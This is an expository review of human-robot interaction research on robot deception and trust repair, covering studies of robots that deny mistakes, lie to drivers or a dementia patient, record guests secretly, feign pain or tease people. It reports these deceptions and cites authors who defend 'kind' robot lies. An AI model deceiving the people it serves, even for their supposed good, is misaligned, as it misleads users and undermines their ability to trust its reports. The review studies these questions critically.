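Attempts to repair trust become less convincing when a robot keeps making mistakes. In Esterwood and Robert (2023), *Three Strikes and you are out!*, a robot co-worker made repeated mistakes and responded each time with an apology, denial, explanation or promise. The experiment had 240 participants, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). After three mistakes, none of the four responses had fully restored people's opinion of the robot's overall trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations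 and promises did restore their opinion of its benevolence. Denials were consistently the least effective.

Denial may fail partly because several denials are less likely to all be true than one. If there is a 30% chance, each time something goes wrong, that someone or something other than the robot is to blame, a single denial is quite believable. But if the robot denies blame for three incidents with independent causes, the chance that all three denials are true is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3%.

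Promises have a similar weakness, because the next failure breaks them. *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that a robot that broke a promise lost significantly more trust than one that offered a general apology. That study was also about repeated failures, not planned deception, but a person who remembers the promise may start to see an unreliable robot as dishonest.

When a robot makes several mistakes, the effect of repair may also depend on which mistake it follows. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which repairs made a significant difference to trust only after the second of three breaches. Perhaps people easily overlook a first mistake and have made up their minds by the third. The result could also be due to chance, since it appeared at only one of the three points.

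None of these experiments tested repeated lies. A second lie would probably do more damage than a second error, because it would also show that the apology for the first lie was worthless.

### Does it help if people think the robot has feelings?

An apology expresses regret, so it may mean little to someone who thinks a robot cannot regret anything. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested this with 400 people, using a box-sorting task like the one described earlier, set in a virtual warehouse. Before the task, participants rated how capable they thought the robot was of conscious experience, including emotions and sensations such as pain, and of planning and pursuing goals. In four groups, the robot again made three mistakes, and it either apologised, promised to do better, denied each mistake or said nothing. In a fifth group, it made no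 mistakes.

Apologies and denials were more effective with people who thought the robot capable of more conscious experience. Promises were no more effective with these people, and the robot's perceived ability to plan made no difference to any of the attempts to repair trust. Esterwood and Robert suggest that a robot seems more sincere when it seems to have feelings.

People who credited the robot with more feeling tended to keep a little more trust in it even when it said nothing. This relationship was significantly stronger when the robot apologized than when it stayed silent (p = 0.025), but it was not significantly stronger when the robot made a denial (p = 0.147). The researchers did not experimentally vary how much feeling people saw in the robot, so people who saw more may have been more forgiving for some other reason.

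Designers could try to use this result by giving robots a friendlier manner or describing them as having emotions. Esterwood and Robert acknowledge that this may be deceptive, since many scholars think robots have no emotions. It would count as deception under Bond and Robinson's definition if the impression were false and helped the robot stay in use. The original breach in the warehouse was only an error, so a robot that pretended to be sorry would introduce deception, as the false denial in the experiment did.

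### When is regained trust deserved?

In the delivery study, trusting the robot again could leave people worse off. Participants gained 50 points when the robot delivered the medicine by itself, lost 100 when it failed and gained 30 for steering it. With a success rate of 75%, sending the robot alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half of the 30 for steering. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. Judged by points alone, without counting the effort of steering, every reply that kept trust high encouraged people to make the worse choice.

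This applies to the sympathetic replies as well as to denial. The robot said in its long explanation that a staff member had cleaned its lens, and it promised in its apology to do better, but the success rate stayed at 75% whatever the robots said. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before it tries to win back trust, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. After a lie, the equivalent is to change whatever led the robot to lie.

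An apology or explanation is evidence that a robot will not lie again only if a robot that will not lie again is more likely to give it than one that will. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance that a robot will lie again. If its program produces the same apology in either case, hearing the apology should leave that estimate at 40%. An independent test would be better evidence. If robots that will not lie again pass the test 95% of the time and robots that will lie again pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of another lie to about 7%.

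Compensation at least costs the robot's owner something. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* compared compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence after both moral and performance violations, and found that it repaired trust most effectively. Compensation gives people good reason to feel less wronged, but if the payment is small compared with what the owner gains from the robot's lies, it gives them little reason to expect honesty.

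The timing of an apology or promise can also affect how much chance people have to check it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, studied a robot that guided people badly, through error rather than deceit, before a simulated office evacuation. Its apologies and promises worked better when it asked people to follow it again than straight after the mistake. In a real emergency, people would have almost no time to find out whether the robot had improved.

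An honest explanation can restore some kinds of trust in a robot but not others. In the military game by Kox and colleagues, one partner blamed its weak sensor for the blast. Its ratings for benevolence and integrity recovered almost fully, but its ability rating was only 3.0 out of 5, down from 4.0 before the blast. Both results are sensible, because the partner meant well but had a weak sensor.

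By the same standard, the best reply in the driving study would be the one that explained the lie, even though a plain "I am sorry" won back more trust. A driver who hears only "I am sorry" may think the sensors were faulty, have them checked, and go on believing the robot's warnings. A driver who hears the explanation learns that the robot will say something false if it thinks the driver is too upset to be careful. That driver may forgive the robot but still has good reason to doubt its next warning in an emergency.

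## Which deceptions by robots do people accept, and which do they condemn?

People approve of some lies by robots and strongly condemn other deceptions, apparently depending on what the robot misrepresents and who benefits. But someone can approve of a deception and still trust the robot less afterwards, and the main survey of approval did not measure trust.

### What does the robot misrepresent?

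In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher sorts robot deception by what the robot deceives people about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. Hidden state deception conceals an ability or internal state that the robot has. One of his examples is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while filming them with a concealed camera. Superficial state deception suggests an ability or feeling that the robot lacks, such as pain.

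Danaher holds that a robot deceives when it sends a signal that breaks the expectations normally attached to it, and does so for an ulterior purpose, either its own or that of someone behind it. Unlike Bond and Robinson's definition, this one does not require the deceiver to benefit, so it clearly includes a lie told purely for the listener's sake.

The categories overlap. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, points out that a robot that fakes pain also hides the fact that nothing can hurt it. But some cases fit one category much better than the others, and researchers can ask people about those.

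### A lie, a hidden camera and a complaint

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, analysed the answers of 498 people recruited online. Each person read one of three stories:

- Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, and reminding her could be painful. The robot says he will be home soon.
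- Alex stays in a rented house in an area that has had a string of robberies. A robot cleans the house and, without Alex's knowledge, records video.
- A robot in a home goods store helps a worker called Anita carry a couch. It has no feelings, but it says that it will be really sore tomorrow. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help instead.

Participants rated their approval of the robot's behaviour from −100 to +100 and its deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said in their own words how they would justify the behaviour and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

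| | Lie to Maria | Hidden camera | Complaint of soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Offered one of the common justifications | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Said it could not be justified | 6% | 36% | 23% |
| Named another deceiver | 21% | 80% | 25% |

People found the lie to Maria and the complaint of soreness about equally deceptive, but their average approval ratings were 62 points apart. How deceptive people find something is therefore a poor guide to whether they object to it. Approval of the lie also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so a good many people probably disapproved of it.

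Those who justified the lie mostly said it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. To justify the camera, 23 people suggested security and 15 suggested checking the quality of the cleaning. Nearly everyone who justified the complaint said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. These answers do not show that people accepted the behaviour, because the question asked everyone to think of a justification.

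Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that the stories differ in more than the kind of deception. The lie protects Maria, whereas the video presumably serves the owner of the house, and the complaint leaves another worker with a couch to carry. People may also object to being filmed in their bedroom even if the robot doesn't hide the camera. Researchers could test whether purpose matters more than the kind of deception by swapping the purposes. A care robot might hide a fall sensor from a patient who would refuse to wear one, or tell Maria that her husband wants her to buy something. If purpose matters more, people should object less to the hidden sensor than to the new lie.

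Rosero and colleagues compare the camera story with a real case reported by *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. Test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed people at home, including someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images to train software, and some images later appeared on social media. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people had agreed to having images collected. Even if a user agreement makes such recording legal, people may not expect it.

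### Do people blame the robot or someone else?

Four fifths of the people who read about the hidden camera said someone besides the robot was being deceptive, and most of them named the owner or manager of the house. In the other stories, at least three quarters named nobody besides the robot, and those who did usually chose the programmer. Readers of the camera story can easily think of a human culprit because an owner has obvious reasons to watch a guest, whereas nobody in Maria's story has a comparable motive.

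Many people also excused the designers while acknowledging their role. Of those who said the complaining robot was only following its program, 62% did not name anyone else as a deceiver.

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, compared a robot with a person who behaved in exactly the same way. He analysed 333 people's responses to a story about a hotel receptionist called Ken, who was described to some as an experienced employee and to others as an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want visitors, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. She is in her office in one version of the story, but in another she has just gone out, so his statement is accidentally true.

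| | Human, statement false | Robot, statement false | Human, statement true | Robot, statement true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Said Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

The figures for intention are derived from Kneer's published regression. People's judgments of the human and the robot differed significantly only on intention, and only when the statement was true. They blamed the two about equally, and blamed both more when the statement was false.

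When the statement was true, most people said Ken had lied, but fewer than 20% said he had actually deceived the guest. So many people judge whether something is a lie by what the speaker believes and intends.

The story described what Ken knew and thought, so readers did not have to work out whether the robot had made an error, as people must when a real robot says something false. Kneer's result shows that people will blame a robot for lying if they accept that it has beliefs and makes decisions, but not how often they would accept this about a robot at a real reception desk.

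People may be more lenient when they think of a machine as programmed. Rosero and colleagues describe research by Gratch and Fast in which students received harsh feedback while studying. The students blamed a computer agent less if they thought someone had programmed it in advance than if they thought a person was controlling it from another room. The research was about harsh feedback rather than lying, but it suggests that Kneer's result may depend partly on readers being told that the robot made its own decisions.

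Kneer worries that people who blame a robot may blame the humans behind it too little. He cites other experiments in which this happened, but his hotel study did not ask about the manager or the robot's makers. The answers about the complaining robot give the worry only some indirect support, because Rosero and colleagues asked who else had been deceptive, not how much blame each party deserved.

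### Deception for the person's own good

In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin classify deception by motive, separating self-oriented deception, which benefits the deceiver, from other-oriented deception, which benefits the person deceived. They argue that social robots should use only the other-oriented kind, and only in suitable situations. Borrowing from criminology, they analyse a deception by its method, motive and opportunity. They count a robot as having a motive if deceiving the person would help that person in the situation.

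Researchers look for situations suitable for robot deception among those where people already deceive each other. Doctors give placebos, and rescuers play down injuries to keep victims calm. A German nursing home had a fake bus stop outside to make it safer for residents with Alzheimer's disease who wandered off to catch a bus home.

Shim and Arkin tested the idea with 34 people aged 58 to 95. Each sorted six kinds of pills into weekly organisers while answering ten memory questions. For each question, a recorded voice read out a list of letters, stopped without warning and asked for the third letter from the end. After each answer, a NAO robot made a happy or a disappointed gesture. For half the participants, the gestures were always honest. For the rest, once a participant had given more than two wrong answers, the robot began making the happy gesture after some wrong answers too, about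 twice per person on average. Everyone also did the task with a screen that turned green or red in place of the robot.

The deception did not improve performance. Deceived participants answered 5.3 questions correctly on average and the others 6.6, a difference that was not significant. But deceived participants reported significantly less frustration (p = 0.044), less time pressure (p = 0.009) and less effort (p = 0.006).

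Shim and Arkin conclude that the false feedback reduced frustration and made people more engaged. The evidence for engagement is weak, because people who reported less effort may have tried less hard after hearing that they were doing well. Shim and Arkin also compared six ratings of workload, and only the result for effort meets the standard correction for that many comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that kind feedback makes a task feel easier, but it provides no evidence that people do the task better.

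The false gestures concerned only the memory questions. False praise for sorting the pills would have been much harder to defend, because someone who learns to sort medicine wrongly could be harmed.

A rehabilitation robot can also deceive patients into thinking they are doing worse than they are. In a study by Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2006), which Shim and Arkin summarise, a robotic therapy system displayed less force than patients were using. Patients responded by pushing harder, which benefited their rehabilitation. Both this display and NAO's gestures, which made people think they were doing better than they were, count as other-oriented deception, but the display makes people work harder and the gestures make them more comfortable. A designer who deceives patients for their own good has to decide whether comfort or effort matters more, and a patient might choose differently.

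### Why approval does not guarantee trust

On average, the older adults in Shim and Arkin's experiment neither accepted nor rejected such deception. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 3.24 to the statement that a robot can hide or misrepresent information if this helps people, and 3.0 to the statement that a robot should always be honest. These averages could mean that most participants were undecided or that they disagreed with each other. Acceptance rose slightly when the question named a specific situation.

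In the driving simulation by Rogers and colleagues, by contrast, not even an explanation fully restored trust in the robot that had lied to get people to slow down. This is compatible with people's approval of the lie to Maria. They were judging a lie told to someone else, who would probably never discover it, whereas the drivers had been deceived themselves. The drivers were also rushing to a hospital, so they may not have seen driving slowly as a benefit. People are likely to be more forgiving of a lie meant to help them if they agree that it helped.

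Even people who approve of a lie have reason to rely less on the robot that told it. Sætra gives the example of someone who always tells their partner that an outfit looks good. The partner may not mind, but can no longer rely on this person's opinion of outfits.

We can estimate the size of this loss from the averages in Shim and Arkin's experiment. Deceived participants gave 5.33 right answers and received about 1.93 happy gestures for wrong ones, so only about 73% of the robot's happy gestures followed right answers, compared with 100% for the honest robot. Anyone who knew this would have to discount the robot's praise, even if they were grateful for it. They could still rely on its disappointed gestures, because it never made those after a right answer.

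The participants, who didn't have this information during the task, rated the robot's feedback as more trustworthy than the screen's (4.42 versus 4.02 out of 5, p = 0.045). The robot and the screen gave the same type of information, so a robot's body may make its well-meant lies easier to believe.

A lie meant to help can sometimes increase trust between people. Sætra cites experiments by Levine and Schweitzer in which such lies increased trust in certain games. A kind lie could plausibly increase trust in the liar's benevolence while reducing trust in their integrity.

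### What happens when a robot teases people?

Play is a different case, because the person may enjoy being deceived. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, the study of an arm that teases people before handing over a model cone, is the fullest test of this. The researchers watched videos of street vendors and identified four features of their routines: small movements that avoid a grasp, near misses, misdirection and exaggerated gestures. They then gave the robot five tricks, which it always performed in the same order:

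1. It bounced the cone from side to side in widening arcs.
2. It twisted the rod so that the cone moved to the far side of the approaching hand.
3. It let the hand come close, then swept the cone away in a large arc.
4. It moved the cone continuously around a circle, away from the hand.
5. It waved the cone out of reach, then offered it for the person to take.

In the medium version, the robot made four bounces and four large arcs and performed each of the other tricks for three seconds. The short version halved these amounts and the long one doubled them. The researchers assigned each person to one length and randomised whether the handover with tricks came before or after the plain one.

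After each handover, participants filled in questionnaires, including the second version of the MDMT. The effect sizes in the table are partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings is associated with the tricks. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Rating | With tricks | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
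| Challenge | Higher | 0.56 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Robot's transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| Person's own competence | Lower | 0.62 |

The tricks affected ratings of reliability more than any of the moral ratings, although deception is usually expected to damage mainly moral trust. This makes sense here, because a robot that keeps withdrawing a cone is unpredictable but has done nothing seriously wrong. Reliability and competence are both part of performance trust, but their ratings moved in opposite directions, so an overall score for performance trust would have hidden part of the result.

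The researchers explain the enjoyment with benign violation theory, which holds that people find a broken norm funny if it also seems harmless. The drop in perceived safety suggests that the tricks did not seem entirely harmless. People who took the cone felt no safer than those who failed, so losing the game does not explain the drop.

Deception may not explain all of the lost trust and safety either. The teasing robot swung a rod quickly near people's hands, while the other handover was direct. Testing a robot that moved just as fast and showily, but didn't dodge the hand, would show how much of the loss came from the movement itself. People also weren't warned that they were about to take part in a performance, whereas someone who buys ice cream from a Turkish vendor may know the routine and choose the stall because of it.

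Participants also said how much they would pay for an ice cream served by the robot. Overall, the tricks made no significant difference. Those who saw the long routine offered an average of $9.87 with the tricks and $4.59 without (p = 0.01). This result needs caution because offers varied a lot for reasons unrelated to the robot. Average offers for the plain handover, which was the same for everyone, ranged from $4.51 to $8.06 across the three groups.

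The researchers suggest using such tricks in entertainment, hospitality or shops, but not where safety and reliability matter most. Their results support this advice for a single encounter, but do not show whether people would still laugh at the ice cream trick the tenth time, or whether they would trust the same robot less in a different job.

### Is deception a betrayal or a social skill?

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most worrying kind because it can betray a relationship. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying from a stranger, and thick relations, such as friendship and family, which carry duties of loyalty. In Danaher's view, a companion robot that shares a person's life and responds with affection can create a thick relation, while a robot that only serves coffee does not. The companion robot betrays the person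 if it secretly works against them for somebody else.

He also argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception. People can't observe another mind directly, so they judge each other's feelings by behaviour, and he thinks they should judge a robot the same way if its behaviour is consistent. His account of betrayal depends on this argument, because a robot can betray a friendship only if the friendship was genuine.

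A survey can show how closely these claims match ordinary opinion, but it cannot refute them, because they are about how people ought to judge robots. Like Danaher, the people surveyed by Rosero and colleagues condemned the hidden camera most. But Alex was not friends with the cleaning robot, so people can strongly condemn hidden recording even without a thick relation. A better test of the betrayal idea would compare how people judge the same camera in a rented house's cleaning robot and in a companion robot that someone had lived with for years.

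The complaint of soreness fits Danaher's view less well, since 55% called it deceptive and only 22% said it was not. But the story stated outright that the robot had no feelings, whereas Danaher's argument applies to cases where behaviour is the best evidence people have.

Sætra is more concerned with the effects on society. He thinks people who are repeatedly deceived learn to trust less. He expects this distrust to spread to dealings between people, and suggests that over a much longer period, culture and even evolution could favour those who trust less.

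Experiments support the first step of this argument, since people who discover that a robot deceived them usually trust that robot less. It is far less clear whether this distrust spreads. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel address part of this question by examining whether an encounter with two simple robots that seem to collude against a person can shape that person's attitudes to robots in general. Sætra's larger claim is about trust between people, and he calls for research on it. His example of the outfit counts against it, since the partner stops trusting only one person's opinion on one subject. He needs a further reason to expect that a robot's lies would make people suspicious of each other.

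Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell defended deceptive robots in a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, arguing that ordinary social life depends on small deceptions, such as praising a colleague's haircut or pretending to care about their favourite team. They think a robot that could do this would seem more like a person and work better in a team. Isaac adds that a robot that could lie might send a murderer away from an intended victim, while an honest one could only stay silent.

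The story about the sore robot partly tests whether such deceptions help a robot fit in. Forty-four readers recognised that the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues, yet average approval was well below zero. However, the complaint also left another worker with the robot's job, which may have lowered approval. The exercise robots that claimed to have feelings or preferences received higher trust ratings than the unsociable one, which supports Isaac and Bridewell. But the higher ratings may have come from the robots' friendliness rather than their false claims. To find out, researchers would need to compare a friendly robot that invents feelings with an equally friendly one that does not.

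Bridewell also argues that nobody has to believe a robot, because listeners can judge what it says by its source, context and content. This is less reassuring when listeners can't check what they're told. Maria can't remember that her husband is dead, and many of the drivers who obeyed the false police warning did so because they thought the robot knew more than they did.

Arkin takes neither side in *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018). He accepts that deception has a recognised place in war and might help in rescue work or dementia care. But he asks whether good intentions are enough to justify giving a robot the ability to deceive, and how anyone could ensure it is used only where its designers intended. He also warns that people may eventually be unable to believe their own devices.

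People approved of the lie to Maria, which suggests that many would accept his example of dementia care. His question about control remains open, because a robot that can mislead Maria to spare her grief could also mislead her to make money for its owner.
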